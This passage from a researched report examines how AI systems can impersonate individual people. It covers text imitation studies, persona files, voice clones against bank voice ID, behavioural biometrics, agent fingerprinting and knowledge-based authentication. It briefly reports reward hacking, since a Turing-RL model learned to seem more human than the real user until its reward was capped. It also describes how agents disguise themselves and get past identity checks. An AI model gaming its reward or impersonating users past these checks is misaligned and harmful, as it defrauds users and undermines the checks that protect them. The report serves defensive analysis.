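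Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for between two and thirteen years, played without knowing that an AI was involved. When the system competed with a friend who was pretending to be the author, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20. Random guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about one time in three, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about one time in four, so the results don't establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it does worse than the author himself.

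Five of the seven friends who mistook the system for the author later mentioned its writing style. Others thought it overdid the style, with too many emojis, three messages that opened the same way, and an expression early in the conversation that the author usually saves for the end. One said the author would have pushed back on an insult that the system let pass. In one round, the author mentioned New Orleans, where he and the friend judging had been for a bachelor party, and the system missed the reference.

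### What the small samples and older models allow one to conclude

Only Shi's study is large enough to compare systems with much confidence. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure for its best system is probably between 35% and 54%, compared with 17% to 33% for the best prompted model and 65% to 76% for real people. These ranges should be somewhat wider, because the same 12 targets and 114 judges appear in many chats. Most judges were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at recognising AI.

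The other two studies each imitate one person. Guo's results show that friends can be much harder to fool than strangers, but another volunteer might have been easier or harder to imitate. The Personal Imitation Game has further problems. The author had to hold two conversations at once, while each copy of the system had only one. Both friends in each group had seen the system's messages in an earlier round. The author helped design the test, built the system and chose the judges from among his friends.

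The results on prompting also depend on how much material the model receives. The Personal Imitation Game's system read about 25,000 tokens of old messages before each reply, while Shi's prompted models received one short chat as a style sample. The larger sample may be one reason the first system, without fine-tuning, could reproduce the author's style well enough to exaggerate it.

Wellyanto and colleagues found that the choice of messages also affects the imitation. An early version that used only messages from WhatsApp, where the author talks to family, was polite and reserved. One that used only messages from the dating app Tinder flirted aggressively. People write differently to different recipients, and a single profile averages over these styles. A long-running assistant could look up the user's earlier messages to the same recipient, although none of these tests measured how much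 this would help.

All three studies used models that were small or already old. Llama-3.1-8B and Guo's Qwen2.5-7B have eight and seven billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. The evidence doesn't support treating their results as the minimum a current assistant could achieve with prompting alone. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model three product reviews by the same Amazon customer and asked for a new review in that style. They then used software that compares writing styles to check whether the customer could have written it. The test covered 100 customers whose style was unusually consistent, which should have made imitation easier.

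Five of the six models passed at most 3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. With each of the two prompts, its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, even though one prompt strongly warned against copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the customers' own reviews with each other, they found 58 such matches.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) reports a similar result for emails, text messages and tweets that GPT-4o rewrote in another person's style. Some of the programs tested were better at rejecting these imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o uses a more varied vocabulary than most people do.

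An imitator may notice a writer's stylistic habit but misunderstand it. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Linguists working on the case saw that he put them in different grammatical positions than she did.

Neither of these two studies tested fine-tuning, which did much better than prompting in Shi's experiment. Both also measured success by testing the imitations against software that compares them with samples of the person's writing. Most people who receive an email don't run such software, and Starbuck's emails deceived real people for years.

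### Training a model to be indistinguishable

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce what the user wrote. This is a rather strict target, because people could answer most messages in several ways. Suppose a friend asks a user whether they're coming out tonight, and the user replies "can't, knackered". "Too tired, sorry" might have been just as typical of them, but the training makes only the first reply more probable.

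Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use a different target, in a method named Turing-RL. The model first goes through ordinary fine-tuning and then writes several candidate replies to each message. A second, much larger model reads some of the person's past messages, the current conversation, and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score *s* from 1 to 7, where 1 means that the real reply is clearly the person's and 7 means that the generated one seems to be. The model then learns to write replies that earn a higher reward:

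reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

If the judge cannot tell the two apart and gives a 4, the reward is 0.5. The reward is capped at 0.67 for any score of 5 or more. Without this cap, the model could increase its reward by seeming more human than the actual human, and in early trials it learned to do so.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a reward for making the same points as the real reply. They then showed 360 people a user's past messages and two replies, and asked which reply was real. In conversations with chatbots, people chose the Turing-RL reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for the copy rewarded for making the same points and 49% for ordinary fine-tuning alone. The margin of error is about five points, so people found the Turing-RL replies slightly more convincing than the real ones. In Reddit discussions, people chose the Turing-RL reply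 50% of the time, which was no better than the copy rewarded for making the same points (52%) but clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning (41%).

Those judges were strangers to the users, so the result is closer to Guo's test with strangers than to the one with friends. Messages to a chatbot also contain fewer shared memories than messages to a sister. The result is still worrying because Turing-RL, built on a model of only eight billion parameters, imitated people who were not in its training data, using only a few of their past conversations and a summary of their traits. GPT-5, a far more capable model, scored little better than the small model had before any training, because its replies were long and cautious like an assistant's.

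Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its training makes such a model well suited to impersonation, and they recommend watermarks and better detectors. But the judge they use in training is a kind of detector. Anyone who can query a detector without limit could use its outputs as a reward in the same way, so a public detector might help to improve imitations.

### Persona files

Turing-RL was about as convincing without a person's past messages, when it had only a summary of their traits, but its replies were then less like what the person actually wrote. A persona file contains this kind of summary.

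*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds such files. It collects documents, emails, chats and screenshots and converts them to a common format, and a language model then writes one description of how the person works and another of how they behave and express themselves. The system packages these descriptions with a record of corrections, so a user can revise the package or return to an earlier version. It has presets for colleagues, public figures and personal relationships. Another agent can use the package without training or access to the original messages.

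In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark named AntiSkillBench to measure how much these files reveal. It consists of conversations between an AI assistant and 50 simulated users, each with a detailed profile covering demographics, background, personality and communication style. A language model played each user in 50 three-turn conversations, for 7,500 user turns in total. The researchers turned the conversations into persona files by three methods, one adapted from *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, and tried each method with three models.

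Across all combinations, the files contained between 55% and 66% of the facts in the profile. With GPT-5.4 and the simplest method, they contained 92% of the facts about communication style, 76% about personality and 58% about background, but only 2% of the demographic facts, such as name and age. An agent that loaded the file answered 54% of direct questions about the user correctly.

Xiang and colleagues also measured whether the agent wrote like the user, by counting expressions typical of that user:

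vocabulary gain = (*with file* − *without*) / (*with full profile* − *without*)

The result is 0% if the file makes no difference and 100% if it helps as much as the complete profile. For communication style it was 87%.

Much of what users reveal about themselves comes out in passing. One simulated user, a critic of television films, mentions being in their thirties when asking how to answer intrusive questions about marriage, babies and burnout. Elsewhere the same user is homesick and wants films that capture Seattle's grey mood, which suggests they were born there, though they don't say so. The user's persona file describes someone who is probably in their thirties, has a dry, exacting voice and often asks for a stricter second draft.

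### Why cleaning the record protects only partly

The first defence rewrites every message in a neutral form before the assistant sees it. It removes personal details that the task doesn't require, along with characteristic phrases, and varies the form so that no new pattern emerges. The second leaves the conversations as they are but adds a false statement about the user to the end of each one. For GPT-5.4 and the simplest method, the share of the profile that still reached the file was:

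| | Demographics | Background | Personality | Communication style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.4% | 58.0% | 75.7% | 92.0% | 63.6% |
| Neutral rewriting | 0.8% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.1% | 51.7% |
| False statements | 2.4% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 88.7% | 58.8% |

Neutral rewriting works well against imitation of style, cutting the vocabulary gain for communication from 87% to 6.5%. It does little to hide personality and background, which show in what people ask for as well as in how they ask. A critic who wants help with a lecture on ethics in television films reveals a lot even if the request is short and plainly worded. Removing names and ages has little effect here because the files contained few of them.

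False statements gave even less protection against imitation of style. With the method from *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, the overall vocabulary gain rose from 19.4% to 20.9%.

A third defence is meant to expose copying afterwards by planting an odd habit in the user's conversations, such as adding a short note about one's mood in brackets whenever someone asks for a number to be checked. If an agent elsewhere shows the same habit, it has probably learned from this user's records. Agents made with two of the copying methods still showed the habit, in the best case 83% of the time. Agents made with the *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* method never did, as it turned the habit into a general tendency to verify things. A thief who summarises the records more heavily may therefore remove the planted habit without knowing it was there.

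All of these figures come from synthetic users, and real users would probably reveal less about themselves per conversation. The instructions for generating the questions required each key characteristic to influence at least five of a user's 50 questions, and asked for catchphrases and verbal habits. Real people often ask an assistant questions that anyone might ask. Simulated users also have no friends who could judge the imitation. The vocabulary measure rewards an agent for using typical expressions, but overusing them was one of the signs that exposed the system in the Personal Imitation Game. AntiSkillBench provides better evidence that summaries retain personal information than that the resulting agent could fool anyone who knows the user.

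Neutral rewriting also has to begin before anyone copies the messages. For people whose messages have already been copied, *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding new ones that suggest the opposite traits. Its system estimates the person's position on 16 traits, such as orderliness and assertiveness, and reverses each one. It then writes natural-looking messages that express several of the reversed traits at once, so that a few additions can counteract a long history. The paper reports that this misleads several systems for building persona files. However, the user's own assistant learns from the same messages, so it would also pick up the false traits unless the user told it which messages to ignore.

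## Voice, typing and touch as proof of identity

The imitations described so far consist only of words. A bank or a phone can also check how a person's voice sounds or how their hands move, which a persona file does not record. A long-running assistant may well record both, and Instinct's privacy policy allows this.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A biometric check compares a new measurement of someone's body or behaviour with an earlier one. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* describes a simple one that the Irish bank offers to customers who phone it. To enrol, a customer proves their identity in the normal way and repeats the phrase "My Voice is my Password". The bank stores a summary of the recording, which it calls a voiceprint. On later calls the customer says the phrase again, and the system scores how closely the new sample matches the voiceprint.

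Nobody says a phrase exactly the same way twice, so the bank has to choose a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that pass the check, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that fail it. Raising the threshold makes false accepts rarer and false rejects more common. If 5% of impostors pass and 1% of customers fail at a threshold of 0.6, then 1% of impostors might pass and 4% of customers fail at 0.7. To compare systems, researchers often report the equal error rate, the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. A bank that loses far more from a forged transfer than from an annoyed customer would choose a higher threshold than that.

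Neither rate shows how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how rare forgeries are. Suppose a bank has 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are forged, and its check has a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 1%:

| | Sessions | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Genuine | 99,900 | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. Catching the five missed forgeries would hardly change this share, but halving the false reject rate would raise it to 16%. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore usually to run a second check rather than lock the account.

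A false accept rate also depends on the impostors in the test. A 5% rate for strangers speaking in their own voices is a poor guide to how often the system would accept a synthetic copy of the customer's voice, or an assistant that has recorded its user for a year.

### What a voice clone needs

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A program uses a sample of the person's voice to read out any text in a similar voice. The sample can be short. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from each person's recorded responses to two prompts, using a company that charges as little as $5 a month. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used interview excerpts that averaged about 12 seconds. Within a day or two, an assistant that accepts voice messages probably has enough audio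 to clone its user's voice.

Speaker verification means checking whose voice is on a recording. In the systems that Tang and Groh tested, a neural network turns each recording into a vector, which is a list of numbers. For two recordings with vectors *a* and *b*, the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. To train a network specifically for this task, developers use recordings labelled with the speaker's name, so that it gives similar vectors to recordings of the same person. The four best such systems had equal error rates below 2%. But the makers of a voice clone want it to resemble its source as closely as possible. Tang and Groh therefore think a bank's system trained only with speaker labels would probably accept clones of a customer's voice, including some that a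 listener would take for somebody else.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) objects to the word "voiceprint" because it suggests a fixed mark like a fingerprint. People produce their voices anew each time they speak, and the recorded sound varies with their health, mood, age, manner of speaking and microphone. Researchers at Bell Laboratories recognised much of this in a classified report in 1944. Lawrence Kersta, who popularised the term in 1962, set aside most of their cautions and reported 99.65% correct identifications, but his test used a fixed group of speakers, isolated words and recordings made around the same time. Modern systems can also perform very well on one set of recordings and much worse under other conditions. A bank has to accept customers who have a cold or a bad line, and that tolerance may also help a cloned voice pass.

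### Whether listeners can tell

The next safeguard is the person who takes the call, such as a bank employee or the user's mother. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of recordings to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same" for all the pairs of genuine recordings of one speaker, 83% of the pairs of a speaker and a clone of their voice, and 11% of the pairs of different people with similar voices.

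Another 300 people heard one recording at a time and judged whether the voice was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Longer recordings and unscripted speech made the task easier, so a listener may do somewhat better on a real call than with a clip of a few seconds.

Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared pairs of recordings of 100 public figures. The first recording in each pair was genuine.

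| Second recording in the pair | Share of answers that it was the same speaker |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| The same person in another recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

The share fell by 10 points when a clone replaced the real person, but by 22 when a real excerpt came from another recording. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, all the speakers recorded themselves through the same web application, which may be why listeners in that study recognised genuine pairs much more easily.

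Tang and Groh suggest training verification systems on listeners' judgements, so that the systems flag clones that sound like somebody else. But listeners rejected 31% of the genuine recordings from another occasion, as well as 41% of the clones. A bank whose system faithfully reproduced their judgements would turn away many real customers.

As clones have improved, people have also become more suspicious of real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and a much wider range of voice generators. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, down from 72.9% in 2021, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical, but not worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The second claim is doubtful, because players who call more recordings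 fake should catch more of the fakes. These players did not, so they probably also found the newer fakes harder to distinguish from real speech. They did worst with voices from commercial services, recognising only 61.3% as fake.

How well listeners detect synthetic voices varies a great deal with the task. Their accuracy was between 60% and 80% in many studies, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). In Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people marked the parts of each recording that they suspected were synthetic, and did worse than chance on fully synthetic recordings. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as human voices. The team had removed breaths and hesitations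 from all the recordings, including the human ones, so listeners lacked some of their usual cues.

Most of these listeners did not know the speaker. The friends of Guo's volunteer did better than strangers with text, but there is some evidence that knowing the speaker does not help with voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites an experiment in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Familiarity may even make clones harder to detect. Earlier research that Tang and Groh review found that people are less likely to mistake two recordings of a familiar speaker for two different people. Someone who is used to hearing their brother tired, drunk or on a train may attribute a clone's oddities to similar causes.

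Training has helped people detect fake voices only a little. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every recording, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after fifteen. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but did not make listeners better at identifying them.

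### Detecting synthetic speech

A bank can add a spoof detector, which estimates whether speech is synthetic. The detector may flag a good clone that passes speaker verification, but it should also pass a stranger's natural voice, so the bank still needs verification to reject strangers. Callers have to pass both checks, so the detector's wrongful rejections of real customers add to those from verification.

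Müller and Choong ran a detector alongside their listening game, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to about 84% for two families of voice generator, one of which dominates freely available software. Müller and Choong also note that such detectors tend to do poorly on generators missing from their training data. They trained theirs on public data as well as their own, so its training data may have included speech from some of the generators in the test.

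About half of the recordings in the game were fake, a far higher share than at a bank. If one call in a thousand were fake and the detector had the same error rate on real and fake speech, fewer than 2% of the calls it flagged would be fake. Some of the synthetic voices would also belong to honest customers. Lavan and colleagues note that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their former voice. A spoof detector would turn these customers away because their voices really are synthetic.

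### Guidelines and bank practice

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency wrote for government information systems, distinguish matching someone's biometrics from confirming that they intend to log in. For example, a phone's front camera may capture its owner's face while they are reading the news. In such cases, NIST requires a separate action to show intent, such as tapping a button. The same reasoning applies to a voice that a microphone picks up during an unrelated conversation.

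NIST also considers whether an attacker could get in by replaying a recorded login. It does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the user enters the same thing every time. A fixed spoken phrase has a similar weakness unless the system can recognise a recording. NIST's current revision adds requirements for detecting injected biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Injection means feeding false data directly into the software, bypassing the microphone or camera.

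Banks and their suppliers have not abandoned voice login. In May 2024, Bank of Ireland announced an investment of more than €34 million in phone and customer systems that were to include voice biometrics (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). Amazon, however, set 20 May 2026 as the end of support for its call-centre product, Connect Voice ID. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand attributes this to Amazon's lack of expertise and investment, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that voice clones had defeated the technology. A few months later, Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced voice biometrics for the company's call-centre software from 15 September.

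Microsoft's version lets a company combine the voice check with one-time passwords and personal questions. Stearns Bank combines biometrics with other factors and with warning signs such as an unfamiliar device, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Combining checks is a reasonable response to the error rates above if the same attacker cannot pass every check. However, a personal question adds little against an assistant that has read the user's email.

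Reports of fraud do not always show which identity check failed. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that thieves used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the bank Fideuram. The title refers to messages, so the case is not clear evidence about voice login.

### How people type and touch

Behavioural biometrics identify people by how they do things. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) gives typing rhythm, gait, touchscreen use and mouse movement as examples. Because people do these things throughout a session, a service can keep checking the user's identity after login, which is called continuous authentication. This could in principle catch a thief who picks up an unlocked phone.

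*BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to verify a phone user's identity by touch. The screen registers the shape of the contact, which depends partly on the form and bones of the finger, while motion sensors record how the phone moves under the touch. A neural network learns how these two signals normally relate. The system can work during ordinary use, and enrolment requires only the legitimate user's data.

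In a test with 38 people, the equal error rate was 0.27%. Even with both error rates that low, only about 27% of the alarms in the earlier bank example would be real. Ling and colleagues also tried three harder attacks: people imitating the user's way of touching the screen, artificial copies of the user's finger, and the user's actual finger moved by somebody else, as could happen during sleep. Each succeeded less than 0.9% of the time. All three are physical attacks by someone holding the phone, so the results do not show how well the check would work against software that already controls the phone.

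Repeating a check throughout a session also gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a check wrongly rejects the user 0.4% of the time and runs once a second. If its errors were independent, about 90% of ten-minute sessions would contain at least one false alarm. A continuous check therefore has to combine evidence over time before it interrupts anyone, which gives an intruder a little longer to act.

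Behaviour also changes more than a fingerprint does. Halim and colleagues mention stress, fatigue, posture and the gradual drift of habits, any of which can make a genuine user look unfamiliar. Their own system identifies people by how they blow on a phone, and uses a language model instead of a fixed threshold to judge whether samples match. Among 50 participants, this raised accuracy slightly, from 99.09% to 99.46%. The sound-analysis component had been trained on other recordings by the same people, so accuracy might be lower for new users.

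Another way to deal with drift is to update the stored profile after successful logins, which NIST permits within limits. But if an assistant acts in the user's accounts and the service accepts some of its sessions as the user's, these updates may gradually cause the service to treat the assistant's behaviour as normal.

### Why an assistant's logs resemble enrolment data

To enrol someone's typing, a service needs to know when they press and release each key. An assistant that logs keystrokes with precise times holds much the same data, even if its developer collected the log to fix bugs or improve suggestions. Recorded pointer movements and voice messages can likewise match what other checks use for enrolment. A thief who copied these records would have something close to the user's enrolment data for several checks at once, and the user couldn't easily change their voice as they could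 a stolen password.

Some kinds of log are much less useful for this purpose. Screenshots like those LongNAP learns from show what the user did but not how their fingers moved. A list of taps and their positions would not contain the raw touch and motion signals that BioMoTouch uses. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by storing the text a user entered and discarding the keystroke timing, which few tasks require.

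Even with data on a person's voice, typing or touch, an imitator still has to produce a convincing signal and get it into the system that checks it. That is harder when the signal comes from a sensor inside a phone than when a website receives a series of clicks.

### Traces that agents leave

Assistants that operate websites have recognisable habits. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 language models the same research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A small script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling and key presses, timed to the millisecond. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which model produced each session.

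The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier found with the share of its guesses for that model that were right. The score reached 96% for the most recognisable model, and the lowest for any model on any set of tasks was 45%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Timing was the most informative part of the record. The classifier did much worse when the researchers disguised the timing, but it largely recovered after they retrained it on disguised sessions.

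The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model see and operate a browser. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than chance on sessions from another, though training on both restored most of its accuracy. Detecting unknown agents was harder still. The researchers left one model at a time out of the training data and tested whether the classifier could detect that the model was new. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.6 for most models. But for the model that was easiest to identify when included in training, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

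Lugoloobi and colleagues assume that a website's operator already knows the visitor is an agent and wants to know which one. They regard identifying the agent mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile operator could choose attacks that work on a particular model. A bank could use the same information for a more benign purpose, such as noticing when an assistant other than the owner's usual one visits an account.

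Such traces are not a lasting guarantee. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents are harder to detect when they imitate human movement.

### Tiny movements of the hand

A liveness check looks for signs that a living person is present, without necessarily establishing who it is. Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Live*, describe one that uses the accelerometer and gyroscope found in ordinary phones. It requires no action from the user. The researchers treat the signal from these sensors as a sum of three parts:

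measured motion = deliberate movement + involuntary micro-movement + noise

The involuntary part comes from the nervous system's control of the muscles, which produces slight variations even in a hand that seems still. A-Live analyzes the signal without trying to isolate this part. It calculates about 50 features from one second of the signal, such as how irregular the motion is and how its energy is spread over different frequencies. About 100 small decision trees turn these features into a score, and A-Live classifies a human as present if the score reaches a threshold.

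The researchers tested A-Live on 101 models of phone and tablet. For the non-human trials, automated scripts operated devices in commercial testing centres.

| | Non-human trials | False accept rate | Human trials | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 61,000 | 0.015% | 3,000 | 0.43% |
| iPhone and iPad | 40,000 | 0% | 2,500 | 0.32% |

The three researchers fixed the threshold beforehand on separate data, which makes the results more credible. They also built a motorized mount that shook a phone in many different ways, and A-Live rejected every attempt made with it. However, the paper does not report how many attempts were made with the mount or how many people took part in the 5,500 human trials. All three researchers work for Aerendir Mobile, the company that developed A-Live.

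The most common impostor in these tests, a phone in a testing centre, was fairly easy to catch. Nobody holds such a phone, so its sensors should record very little of what A-Live is designed to detect. A personal assistant, however, may run on a phone in its user's hand. If it sends a payment while the user is reading something else, the sensors will correctly register a living hand, although the user did not make the payment. None of the tests covers this situation. To handle it, a check would have to connect the hand's movement to the particular tap, as BioMoTouch does to some extent by comparing the touch with the motion it causes.

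A-Live also needs motion sensors, which desktop computers and many laptops do not have. Gharib and colleagues propose that a phone could verify its user for another device, but they leave the design to future work. A positive result shows only that the person holding the phone is human, and that person could be a flatmate rather than the user. The researchers suggest that the same signals might one day identify individuals, but they did not test this.

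### A human, the user, or an agent the user sent

Liveness checks, speaker verification and agent fingerprinting each provide evidence about a different matter. A service may want to know whether it is dealing with a human, whether that human is the user, or whether it is dealing with an agent that the user sent. The answers come apart in ordinary cases:

| Who is acting | A human? | The user? | An agent the user sent? |
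|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief who knows the user's password | Yes | No | No |
| The user's assistant, on an errand from the user | No | No | Yes |
| An agent running on a stolen persona file | No | No | No |

A liveness check tests whether a live person is present, so it would admit a human thief and reject the user's assistant. A perfect check of typing or touch would reject everyone but the user, so it would block an assistant paying the gas bill at the user's request as well as a thief emptying the account. Blocking the assistant would not be an error in the check, because the user isn't there.

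This has already happened to users of Doubao Mobile Assistant, which operates other apps on a phone. Zhu and colleagues report that when it tried to carry out tasks across several apps, it triggered the security systems of WeChat and other large platforms, and many users found their accounts restricted. Platforms may also have a financial motive for such blocks, because they earn money by showing advertisements, and an agent that goes directly to its task skips them.

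Banks are beginning to face the same problem, as Hale (2026) reported in October in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*. The customer may or may not have sent an agent that the bank has not vetted. Blocking every agent would protect customers from the stolen persona file but would also stop errands they had asked for. Letting every agent in because many customers use one would allow those errands but leave customers exposed to the stolen file.

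A service that rejects all agents also gives their developers a reason to make them look human. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need to look human to keep operating on platforms that would otherwise shut them out. If legitimate assistants disguise themselves too, a disguise no longer indicates bad intentions, and the service loses one of its better clues to fraud. South proposes that agents identify themselves and prove what the user has delegated to them. This would remove much of the incentive for disguise, but only if services admit the agents that do so.

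Better measurement of behaviour would not supply that proof. If two customers use the same assistant, with the same model and harness, it will leave very similar traces on a bank's website for both. The bank may be able to tell from the traces which product is acting, but not which customer sent it or what that customer allowed it to do.

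## What a correct response proves when the assistant could have given it

A bank that cannot tell from clicks and typing who is using an account can ask for something that only its customer should know. If the answer is right, the bank normally concludes that the customer gave it. An assistant that can predict the customer's answers weakens this conclusion. The argument has two premises:

1. A response is evidence that the user gave it only if an imitator would have been less likely to give the same response.
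2. The better an imitator's user model, the more likely the imitator is to respond as the user would.

It follows that a correct response proves less as user models improve.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much less. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the response = odds before the response × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(response | user) / P(response | imitator)

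The odds compare the probability that the user is responding with the probability that an imitator is. A response multiplies these odds by the ratio P(response | user) / P(response | imitator), which is the probability that the user would give that response divided by the probability that the imitator would. If the user and the imitator were equally likely to be responding and the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1 in the user's favour, or an 80% probability that the user is responding. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

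### Ten questions about opinions

Suppose a service asks a new user ten opinion questions and stores the answers. Two weeks later, someone asks to reset the password, and the service repeats the questions. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, and simulations with an interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%. If each answer is independent of the others, the chances of matching all ten are:

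user: 0.795¹⁰ ≈ 10.1%

simulation: 0.728¹⁰ ≈ 4.2%

The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, so a perfect score would raise the probability that the respondent is the genuine user from 50% to only 71%. The check would also reject nine genuine users in ten.

The same perfect score is worth far more against an imitator who knows less:

| Imitator | Matches per question | Matches all ten | Likelihood ratio |
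|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 35% | 0.003% | 3,700 |
| Gives the most common answer | 59.3% | 0.5% | 19 |
| Simulation with interview and survey | 72.8% | 4.2% | 2.4 |
| Assistant that recorded the original answers | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |

If an assistant can copy the user's stored answers exactly, a perfect score is evidence that the assistant responded instead of the user, because people change their minds and misremember. Such a score is ten times as likely to come from the assistant as from the user.

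A lower pass mark would admit more genuine users but make a pass even weaker evidence. If eight correct answers were enough, 66% of users and 46% of simulations would pass, a ratio of 1.4. With seven, 87% and 72% would pass, a ratio of 1.2. Adding questions would help, but the service would need about 430 of this kind to bring both the false accept and false reject rates down to 5% against the simulation. It would need roughly 55 against someone who always gave the most common answer.

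Real answers are not fully independent, because a simulation that has misjudged someone's politics will get several political questions wrong together, and some people are more consistent than others. This would change the exact figures, but a difference of seven points per question would still be a weak basis for a ten-question check.

Better questions could make a larger difference. Suppose the service picks ten questions on which the user holds firm and unusual views. The user might repeat 90% of their earlier answers, while a simulation that leans towards common opinions might match only 40%. With a pass mark of eight, 93% of users and 1.2% of simulations would pass, so a user would be about 76 times as likely to pass as a simulation.

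Jakobsson, Yang and Wetzel's *Quantifying the Security of Preference-based Authentication* describes a system for resetting passwords that works on a similar principle. At enrolment, the user picks eight things they like and eight they dislike from a long list that includes karaoke, gardening and the opera. To reset the password, they sort the same sixteen items again. A correct answer earns more points if the user's opinion is hard to guess, and a wrong answer loses points. An earlier design asked for opinions on 96 topics, most of which people didn't feel strongly about. Letting users choose the topics reduced the number to sixteen, and almost no genuine users failed when they returned at least a day later.

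In simulations, an impostor who knew how popular each item was but nothing about the particular user passed less than 0.5% of the time. Jakobsson and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew which preferences tend to go together would do better, and they leave that case to later work. A long-running assistant may know that a user likes opera because it booked the tickets. It may also be able to find an unusual opinion easily in the user's own messages, even if that opinion would be hard to guess from what people in general think.

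### Security questions and a friend's doubts

Security questions ask for facts, such as a first phone number, which an imitator with the right records can look up instead of predicting. *It's no secret* (Schechter, Brush and Egelman, 2009) tested the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for resetting webmail passwords. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months, and acquaintances they would not have trusted with their password guessed 17%. On these figures, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of about 4.7 (0.80 / 0.17) in favour of the user over an acquaintance. Against an assistant that has the answer on file, the ratio is 0.8 (0.80 / 1), so a correct answer is slight evidence that the assistant gave it.

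Harder questions don't solve this problem. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) examined millions of attempts to recover Google accounts and found that the questions with the most secure answers were also the ones whose answers people remembered worst. About 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers. Some users had invented false answers to make them harder to guess, but they did so in such predictable ways that the answers became easier to guess overall. Bonneau and colleagues conclude that services should not rely on secret questions alone. An assistant with good records makes the conflict between security and memory worse, because an obscure answer is harder for the user to remember than for the assistant to look up.

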